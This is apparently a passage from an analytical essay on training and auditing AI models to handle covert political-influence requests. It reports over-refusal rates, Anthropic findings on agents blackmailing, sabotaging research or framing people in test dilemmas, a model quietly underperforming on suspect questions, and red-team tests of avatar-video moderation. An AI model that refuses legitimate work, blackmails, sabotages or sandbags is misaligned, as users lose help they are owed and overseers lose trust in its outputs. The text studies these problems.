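| Disclosed | One | Voters | Write it, and have Maya say that the port company paid for the video |
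| Hidden | One | Voters | Decline to hide the sponsor, and offer the same arguments in the company's name |
| Disclosed | Twenty | Voters | Replace the invented residents with company presenters, and offer questions for interviewing real residents |
| Hidden | Twenty | Voters | Decline, and offer to help the company campaign openly |

Among these eight versions, twelve pairs differ by only one fact, and that fact doesn't always change the right answer. Hiding the sponsor changes little when the audience is staff, but it changes the answer when the audience is voters. A model therefore can't get all eight right by looking at one fact. If it declined whenever the user hid the sponsor, it would wrongly decline the two staff versions that leave out the company's name. If it declined whenever the audience was voters, it would wrongly decline the two versions in which the company is open about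 its role.

The set should also include changes that don't affect whether the assistant should help. If the user opposes the terminal, for example, the script's arguments should change, but the assistant should be just as willing to write it. The developer should repeat the pattern with other subjects, such as a hospital merger or a new soft drink, so that the model doesn't learn a rule about ports. Some versions should leave out the audience, because real users often do.

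### Shortcuts the model might learn

A model can score well on much of such a set without good judgment, for example by refusing anything political. That would give the right result in the cases similar to the twenty fake voters. But the model would fail the version in which Maya openly addresses voters for the port company, because the assistant should write that script.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests can make it refuse harmless ones too. In *Safety for Whom?* (unrelated to the camera test of the same name), López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to refuse requests for political manipulation. Training on refusals alone raised its refusal rate on such requests from 9.47% to 84.75%, but also raised its refusal rate on a set of harmless prompts that only sounded dangerous from 2% to 74%.

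The team had more success training on pairs of prompts about the same topic, one that the model should refuse and one that it should answer. On 1,539 new pairs, this training cut wrongful refusals from 32.94% to 4.16%, but it also cut correct refusals from 91.88% to 87.72%. At those rates, 100,000 requests, 100 of them covert, would result in about 28,750 fewer wrongful refusals and four more cases of wrongful help. If each wrongful refusal does $20 of harm, the training is worthwhile unless each extra case of wrongful help does more than about $138,000 of harm. Most real requests are easier than these pairs, so both changes would probably be smaller in practice. The two prompts in each pair also ask for different text, whereas an honest port company and a hidden sponsor may want the same script.

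Developers can also reduce refusals without retraining. In *Please refuse to answer me!*, Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2026) compared the words a model was likely to produce with and without an extreme safety instruction to find which words belonged to a refusal, then raised or lowered the chance of those words as the model wrote. On average, refusals of harmless queries fell by 10.35%, and refusals of malicious ones rose by 0.13%. This helps a model that is generally too cautious, but it doesn't teach the model why twenty residents are appropriate in a training room but not in an election.

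The model can also learn to rely on the phrase "HR training" alone if every staff example contains it and no voter example does. To test for this, the developer can add the phrase to the start of a request for twenty residents who will post from separate accounts, which the assistant should still decline. The developer can also remove it from the plain staff script and check that the assistant still writes the script.

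Models can also learn to distrust an explanation. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests from student teams defending networks in an official competition. The models refused 21.8% of the requests in which a student mentioned being authorised, compared with 11.6% of the rest. When the researchers removed the mention from the same tasks, the rate fell to 13.7%. The models also refused requests with words such as "exploit" 2.72 times as often as neutral requests. A script-writing model could learn to react the same way to "voters" or "grassroots". The models studied were from 2024, but Claude Opus 5.5 also became less helpful in the later cybersecurity test when users explained their work.

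A model that adds a warning to every script is harder to catch, because a cautious grader may like the warnings. The plain staff script, a playwright's scene and a script that a human employee will read on camera all expose the habit, because none of them needs a warning. The version with twenty fake neighbours addressing voters is also a useful test, because writing those scripts is wrong even with a warning attached.

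The model might even write a poor script on purpose without telling the user. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave 129 two-choice questions to Claude 3.5 Haiku. It answered all of them correctly at first, but only 48.1% after the researchers added a sentence suggesting a harmful purpose. The format left little room for an open refusal, so the model may behave differently when it can explain itself. A grader can check for deliberately poor scripts by comparing what the model writes for trusted and suspicious versions of a request. The assistant should tell the user about any deliberate difference in what it provides.

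Asking a model to reason before it answers doesn't reliably prevent shortcuts. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) examined four open models and concluded that the models' safety reasoning often acted as a "rubber stamp" for a predetermined answer. Kim and Kumar instead reward the model for exploring a harmful idea in its reasoning, up to a cap, and separately for giving a safe final answer. When they applied the combined reward to the whole output, the reasoning became more harmful than necessary and the answers to harmless requests got worse. Training was stable when they applied each reward only to its own part of the output. The resulting 1.5-billion-parameter model did about as well as an earlier 7-billion-parameter model.

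A script-writing model could use its reasoning to work out what a hidden sponsor would do with twenty residents, then look for an ordinary project that explains the request. But the developer would need a different judge of harm, because the general moderation tool Kim and Kumar used would probably not flag Maya.

### What *Teaching Claude Why* tested

A model that avoids every shortcut on the port set may still fail on requests that look different. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem at Anthropic with another kind of misbehaviour, using fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22% of the time on average.

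The team first trained the assistant on about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the test and in which it always behaved well, but misbehaviour fell only to 15%. They then produced new replies using an extra instruction that encouraged the assistant to think about its values, and removed the instruction before training. In these replies, the assistant acted much as before but explained its actions. The best version of this training reduced misbehaviour to about 3%, and to about 1% with more data.

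Those gains came from training on near-copies of the test, which did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits covering a wider range of situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such examples, almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

Kutasov and colleagues think the narrow training treated a symptom of a wider gap in Claude 4's safety training, which had consisted mostly of chats in which the model had no tools to use. On their account, when the model acted as an agent, it fell back on what it had absorbed from its original training text, which includes plenty of science fiction about badly behaved AIs. Training on near-copies of the test taught it how to act in one kind of story but didn't fill that gap. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in a dilemma had a name other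 than Claude, which gives some support to this explanation. The team says it can't fully explain several of its results.

Training did better with a less obvious set of examples, in which users ask for advice on ethical dilemmas they face and the assistant gives considered answers in line with Claude's constitution. Three million tokens (words or parts of words) of this advice improved the test results as much as about 85 million tokens of near-copies had, and the resulting model also did best on the audits. In the last and most important step, Claude reread each conversation beside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the reply. When the team skipped that step, misbehaviour was 19%.

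For scripts, the equivalent would be advice to the people who commission them. A campaign manager might ask whether an agency may post as local residents if every claim is true, or a press officer might ask when a client's name can stay out of a video. The developer would train the model on the advice and test it on scripts. The comparison is limited because the agent tempted by blackmail had the facts it needed to see that blackmail was wrong. An assistant writing for Maya often doesn't know who will post the video, and it can't learn that from practice in ethical reasoning.

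### How far the training carries over

Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), from another team at Anthropic, was less hopeful, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey was explaining the priorities of the team that studies Claude's internal workings, so the remark is hard to compare with Kutasov and colleagues' percentages. In both accounts, the effects of training can easily stay narrow. The accounts differ mainly in how much confidence they give a developer that reasons and varied examples will fix this.

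Other results are mixed. Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AIs behave well. In one experiment this cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and in others the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that, with a similar method, a model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs scored about the same on realistic chat and agent tests as one trained on documents about badly behaved AIs. OpenAI describes its results as early, and the two groups used different documents and models.

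Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report more encouraging results in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents search for training methods to reduce ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test that the agents hadn't used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* adds that the team didn't check whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. All ten faults already had public benchmarks for the agents to work against, and a developer who wanted to use this approach on presenter scripts would first have to build one.

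Success can also depend on the model. OpenAI reported broad improvements from reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios that called for traits such as truthfulness. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on one open model but got much weaker ones on others. They suspect that their artificial examples weren't good enough for those models, or that the newer models had less room to improve. Developers should therefore expect to repeat the training, or at least the checks, for each new model.

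The evidence favours training on a varied set of examples with good reasons over training on thousands of near-identical port scripts. It also gives the developer a reason to keep some subjects, such as the hospital merger, out of the training data and test the model on them.

### Where the labels come from

Somebody also has to decide which replies are right, and experts disagree. When researchers checked ten supposedly harmful political prompts against OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline. Grading by majority vote would hide such disagreement. If six of ten experts would give the port company twenty scripts for its own presenters, and four would rather help it interview real residents, the model would learn that offering to help with interviews was wrong. It would be better to accept both replies and penalise only those that nearly all the experts reject.

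Asking narrower questions also helps. The developer can show voters the video to test whether they would take Maya for a real resident. Whether the deception justifies a refusal is a value judgement, which the company should settle in the written guidance, where other people can criticise it.

AI graders are cheaper than experts, but they work best on simple questions. Kim and Kim's grader agreed well with human reviewers about whether a reply had really complied, scoring 0.81 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Deciding whether the model should have complied is much harder. Kutasov and colleagues tried choosing training examples with Anthropic's preference model, which predicts which replies people prefer. This worked worse than checking that the assistant had behaved well, probably because the preference model's ratings were unreliable on such dilemmas.

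Automation can also lose the difficult cases. When López-Ávila and colleagues tried once to produce a suitable refusal for each prompt, they failed for 8,009 prompts, or 19.88%. Dropping those prompts might remove the hardest examples. Repeated attempts with stronger instructions reduced that number to 79. But this fuller set was the one that led the model to refuse 74% of the harmless prompts, so a developer who recovers hard refusals should also add matching requests that the model ought to answer.

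Customer appeals can be an easy source of training labels, since each successful one identifies a likely mistake, but they overrepresent persistent customers. Suppose a company wrongly refuses 1,000 agencies and 1,000 small charities, and one agency in 10 appeals but only one charity in 100. If every appeal succeeds, the training data will contain 100 agencies and 10 charities. The developer can correct the balance by counting each agency's case 10 times and each charity's 100 times, but only if it knows the two appeal rates. Even then, 10 charities are very few to learn from. A random sample of refusals would provide better data. Appeals can also produce wrong labels, because a hidden sponsor with a good cover story can win one.

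Banned accounts send real covert requests, but they also send many ordinary ones. The Kenyan marketer also promoted shops, and the user who ran the Central African radio station asked for job descriptions. Suppose a banned account sent 200 requests, and 10 of them revealed the deception. If the developer labelled all 200 as requests to decline, 190 of the labels would be wrong, and the model might learn to decline requests for job descriptions.

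Reviewers should instead label each request by what the assistant could have known at the time, including from earlier in the conversation. By that standard, the Kenyan user's order for tweets that looked spontaneous is a good example of a request to decline. A Stop News request for a French translation, with nothing suspicious earlier in the conversation, is a good example of one to fulfil, even though it served a covert operation.

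## Whether the judgment can be audited

Even with good labels, a developer can't tell from the training data how its model will treat future customers. Finding out requires an audit, ideally by someone outside the company, on a subject that wasn't in the training data, such as a new bus depot.

### Pairs that differ by one fact

The auditor can follow the pattern of the eight port requests and write pairs that differ by one fact. In one pair, a bus company might want twenty invented residents either for drivers to practise on or for videos aimed at voters. In another, the user could either support or oppose the depot.

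The auditor sends each request ten times, each time in a new conversation. Assistants choose their words partly at random, so a single reply may not be typical.

Reviewers then grade the replies without knowing which model wrote them. If the changed fact shouldn't matter, the auditor can also hide the request and ask reviewers to compare only the scripts. Reviewers can't favour either side if they don't know which script went to the depot's opponent.

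The results should include three figures. The wrongful refusal rate measures how often the model refuses requests that deserve help, and the wrongful help rate measures how often it helps with requests it should decline. Consistency is the share of requests for which the model makes the same decision in all ten replies. It needs its own figure because a model that refuses everything is perfectly consistent.

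Two models with the same accuracy score can make very different mistakes. Suppose an audit has 400 requests that a model should help with and 100 that it should decline. One model wrongly refuses 40 and wrongly helps with 10, while another wrongly refuses 4 and wrongly helps with 46. Both are 90% accurate, but the first refuses a tenth of the honest requests and the second writes nearly half of the deceptive scripts. Developers could publish the accuracy score and both error rates in their system cards, the reports on testing that accompany new models.

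AI judges can do some of the grading against a company's written rules, as they did in SpecEval, but such an audit misses anything the rules don't cover. A model could follow OpenAI's rule on political manipulation and still write scripts for twelve fake neighbours to deliver to the general public.

### How many requests an audit needs

Suppose the auditor wants to know whether a model refuses 5% of one group of requests and 10% of another. A standard formula gives the number of requests needed in each group:

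*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two refusal rates. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, which is the chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which is the chance of detecting a real difference of this size. With rates of 0.05 and 0.10, the calculation is 7.84 × 0.1375 ÷ 0.0025, or about 430 requests per group. Telling 5% from 20% takes about 70 requests per group, and telling 5% from 6% takes more than 8,000.

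The 430 requests have to be independent. If an auditor sends 43 requests ten times each, the ten replies to each request will tend to agree. If the correlation between them is 0.5, the 430 replies carry about as much information as 78 independent ones. Auditors need to repeat requests to measure consistency, but they still need a varied set of requests.

Pairing reduces the sample an audit needs because the auditor can ignore pairs in which both versions got the same answer. Suppose that, in 430 pairs, the model refuses both versions 13 times, only the first version 8 times and only the second 30 times. The refusal rates are about 5% and 10%. If the changed fact made no difference, the 38 one-sided refusals should split roughly evenly, and a split as uneven as 8 to 30 would happen by chance in about one in 2,000 audits. At these rates, about 260 pairs would have given the audit an 80% chance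 of detecting the difference.

### The same request from different countries

Many of the operators in the published cases wrote in Russian or Chinese. A model or filter trained on those cases could learn to treat nationality as evidence of guilt. To check for this, the auditor can send the same plain staff script as if from port companies in Rotterdam, Mombasa, Vladivostok and Qingdao.

Nationality is weak evidence even where it has some value. Suppose covert requests are five times as likely as legitimate ones to come from a certain country. If 1 in 1,000 requests overall is covert, there would still be about 200 legitimate requests from that country for each covert one, so the assistant should write the script.

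The audit should vary language and location separately. A Rotterdam company may write in Russian because some of its dockers speak it, and a company in Vladivostok may write in English. If the model refuses the Vladivostok company in both languages, the company's location is probably the reason. A poor script in Swahili is harder to interpret, because the model may write Swahili badly. The auditor can compare it with a Swahili script about hard hats, which nobody would find suspicious. If only the script about the terminal is poor, suspicion is the more likely explanation.

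Native speakers should write the requests and grade the replies, because a phrase like "our town" may be ordinary company language in one country and a claim to live there in another. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes a large exercise of this kind, in which the nonprofit Humane Intelligence and a Singapore government agency tested models for cultural bias across nine countries and languages in late 2024. The exercise used red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Red-teaming is a good way to find problems, but the auditor would still need matched requests to measure how often they occur.

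Comparing many countries also produces false alarms. With twelve independent comparisons at 5% significance, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46%. The auditor should therefore use a stricter threshold or repeat any surprising result with new requests.

### Finding where the answer changes

A fixed set of requests reveals little about a model that gets nearly all of them right or nearly all of them wrong. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) proposes Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, which searches for requests that a particular model passes about half the time.

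The search starts with a plain request and adds up to three features that make it harder. To test for wrongful refusals, Wang and colleagues collected 1,500 plain requests and 52 features known to trigger needless refusals. The model answers the resulting request repeatedly, and the request gets a score based on *p*, the share of replies that pass:

*score* = 1 − 2 × |*p* − 0.5|

If 20 of 40 replies pass, the score is 1. If 30 pass, it is 0.5, and if all 40 pass or all 40 fail, it is 0. The search then favours requests and features that have scored well. It tends to add features when requests are too easy for the model and remove features when requests are too hard.

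To compare models, Wang and colleagues put requests and models on one scale, calibrated with nine open-weight models. The chance that a model passes depends only on its ability, θ, minus the difficulty of the request, β:

*chance of passing* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − β))

When the two are equal, the chance is 50%. The search worked fairly well on the nine models. For wrongful refusals, the requests it found for each model had an average predicted pass rate between 48% and 61%.

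Falcon-H1R-7B, one of five other models measured, had the highest score for refusing harmful requests and the lowest for answering harmless ones. Its fitted scores imply that it would refuse about 97% of harmful requests of medium difficulty but answer only about 10% of harmless ones. An audit that counted only correct refusals would have ranked it first.

For presenter scripts, the auditor could increase the number of invented residents and see where the answer changes. Suppose a model writes three residents in all 40 attempts, eight in 21 and twenty in 2. Two honest trainers who sent the same request for eight could then get opposite answers. If the change also comes at eight when the audience is voters, the model's answer probably depends on the number of residents and not on who will watch.

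The method only partly solves the problem of grading ambiguous requests. Each request comes from either a harmful or a harmless collection, so the right answer is settled in advance, and an AI judge marks each reply as a pass or a fail. A request therefore counts as near the boundary when the model's replies to it sometimes pass and sometimes fail, even if experts would agree on the right answer. A request for twenty scripted residents with no stated audience belongs in neither collection, so the auditor would first have to decide what a good reply looks like.

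Wang and colleagues also warn that repeating a request doesn't remove the judge's biases. Because the search looks for difficult requests, the failure rate on them doesn't measure how often ordinary customers encounter failures.

### Replies between yes and no

A pass-or-fail mark also doesn't show what the user received. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classifies replies in more detail. It first records whether the model delivered all, part or none of what the user asked for, regardless of what the model said it was doing. A model may announce a refusal and then provide the material anyway, or agree and then not provide it. For replies that deliver none of the requested material, the paper also records the reason given and features such as apologies, criticism and alternatives.

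Researchers sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models. The models complied fully in 17% of cases, partly in 4% and not at all in 77%, while a provider's safety filter blocked the remaining 2%. About 39% of the refusals included substantial help with something safer. A yes-or-no count would treat those replies the same as bare refusals. For example, if a trainer asks for twenty residents and receives twenty labelled character cards, that count could record the best available answer as a failure.

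Refusals also differ in what they imply about the user. In the study, 70% of refusals included an ethical reason, which implies that the request was wrong. That may be appropriate for someone who wants help with a violent crime, but a training manager who asked for a welcome video would reasonably take offence.

All the prompts were harmful, so the study doesn't measure wrongful refusals. An auditor could use the same categories for legitimate scripts but would need to add a measure of quality. Under Li and colleagues' scheme, a dull script that covers everything the user asked for still counts as full compliance, and an alternative counts regardless of its quality. One practical measure is how many minutes a training manager needs to make the script usable. If a script takes five minutes to fix when the user supports the terminal and twenty when the user opposes it, the model has weakened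 its answer without refusing.

The subtler categories also need more human checking. Two human coders agreed completely on whether the model had complied, and an AI judge matched their labels in 95 of 100 cases. The judge was right in only 83% of cases about whether a refusal contained a useful alternative. Auditors should also record filter blocks separately, since filters caused nearly all of the closed models' refusals in CyberDualEval.

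### Outside tests of avatar tools

Outsiders have tested Synthesia's moderation several times. In the summer of 2024, the company hired two investigators, one a former US National Security Agency analyst, who spent a month trying to get harmful videos past its moderation. According to Synthesia's *Navigating the complexities of content moderation* (2024), its systems blocked every attempt at polarising, news-like content. But a slightly altered video with false claims about COVID-19 got through because a human moderator made a mistake after the software flagged it.

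The investigators also found that some rejections could confuse honest customers. Synthesia had cited its misinformation policy when rejecting an accurate video about current affairs, but the real objection was that only news organisations could use stock avatars for news. A customer given the misinformation explanation would think the company was accusing them of lying, and wouldn't know what to change. An audit should therefore grade the explanation as well as the decision.

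A larger test followed in October 2024 at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. Humane Intelligence ran it with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. The 30 highest scorers from an earlier online exercise attacked systems from four companies, including Synthesia.

Synthesia's head of security, Martin Tschammer, reports that the testers made over 40 attempts to create avatars, and that the company blocked every attempt to copy someone without consent. Some testers fed stock footage into the webcam, and others combined one person's face with another's voice. The testers also made over 75 attempts to create videos that broke six content policies, including the one on politics. One video got through. Its script, generated by ChatGPT, made a confusing claim about sunlight and cancer.

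If the attempts were independent, one miss in 75 is compatible with a true miss rate of anywhere from almost zero to about 7%. Tschammer doesn't say how many attempts were political. If a sixth were, or about twelve, a system that missed one political video in five would still have a 7% chance of blocking all twelve.

The test also couldn't show whether Synthesia can tell an honest political video from a covert one. The company had announced restrictions two weeks earlier under which it could reject a political script read by a stock avatar without considering whether anyone was hiding a sponsor. The testers checked that the system accepted avatars of themselves, but Tschammer doesn't describe a similar check with legitimate scripts, so there is no rate of wrongful refusals.

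Other accounts of the event give little help in checking the result. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* reports that testers found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards, but that the results never became public. In a blog post, *Red Teaming 2*, one tester recalls that the group set out to exploit systems that included video avatars, and adds "boy howdy, did we", but doesn't say which systems failed. Kennedy and colleagues describe how the exercise worked but give no results for Synthesia. NIST did publish a pilot report, Amironesei, Godil and colleagues' *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, but it covers three other scenarios, including television spoilers and meal planning. Synthesia deserves some credit for disclosing its own miss, but a company's account of its own test is weaker evidence than a published set of results.

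The comparison by the Belgian broadcaster RTBF has the same weakness. In 2026 RTBF tested several AI video tools for a programme about scams, *IA, la fabrique à arnaques* ("AI, the scam factory"). Voica writes that Synthesia blocked non-consensual deepfakes, political propaganda, racist content and cryptocurrency scams, while several competitors produced all of them. If so, the tools differ a great deal, and moderation can stop at least the obvious cases. But Voica works for Synthesia and doesn't name the competitors, describe the scripts or say how many attempts RTBF made. The reported results also cover only harmful requests, so a tool that blocked every video would have done just as well.

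### Why a prompt has no true intent to score

An audit needs a right answer for each request. The right answer is easy to determine when a user says that twenty fake residents will post from separate accounts. It is much harder to determine for the plain port script, because either an honest company or a hidden sponsor could order it.

The auditor could label some copies of the request "honest" and others "covert", but the labels would describe people the model can't see. If an audit contains 500 copies of each, a model that writes every script scores 50%, as does a model that refuses every request. A model that guesses at random also scores about 50%, so the score doesn't measure judgment. As with training labels, it is fairer to assess whether the reply was reasonable given what the assistant could see.

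In principle, an auditor could check an assistant's guidance against many cases, as one would check a weather forecaster's record. Rain on one day doesn't show that a 10% forecast was wrong, but rain on half of all such days does. Similarly, if the guidance is based on an estimate that 9% of requests for twenty residents are covert, about 90 of every 1,000 should turn out to be. If 400 did, the assistant should be much more cautious. This check is difficult in practice because nobody learns the truth about all 1,000 requests.

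### Experts, investigators and appeals

Auditors have three imperfect substitutes for the missing truth.

| Substitute | Mistakes it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Expert judgment | Wrongful refusals and wrongful help | The user's real purpose |
| Later account findings | Mainly help for covert users | Operators who avoid detection |
| Appeals | Wrongful refusals | Customers who give up, and all wrongful help |

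Expert judgment is the best basis for the main score because experts can identify both kinds of mistake and can use the same information as the assistant. They shouldn't know whether the company later banned the account. If five experts grade each request, the auditor can report separate results for the requests on which at least four agree.

Experts may also misjudge how a reply affects the people who receive it. In its pilot evaluation, NIST (2025) combined expert annotators' judgments with users' perceptions of the systems. For scripts, the equivalent would be asking training managers whether they could use them.

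Of the three, only account findings can uncover a user's real purpose, but they are incomplete. Suppose 100 of 100,000 requests are covert, the assistant helps with all of them, and investigators later identify 20. The company would count the other 80 as honest. If investigators found only 10 the following year, covert use might have fallen by half, or operators might have become better at hiding. Investigating a random sample of accounts would give a fairer estimate, but at that rate the company would have to examine about 1,000 accounts to find one covert operator.

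Account findings are more useful for testing the experts' assumptions. If investigators keep finding covert operators behind requests that experts considered harmless, the experts should look for a signal they missed. Before adding that signal to the guidance, they should check how often honest users also show it.

Appeals arrive sooner. Synthesia answered them within 48 hours in 2024, according to Voica. But the company's appeal figures allow only a very wide estimate of how many removals were mistaken, and when an assistant refuses a request in a chat, the user may just reword it instead of appealing. A company can still send appealed refusals to the expert panel, mixed with uncontested ones so that the experts don't know which were appealed.
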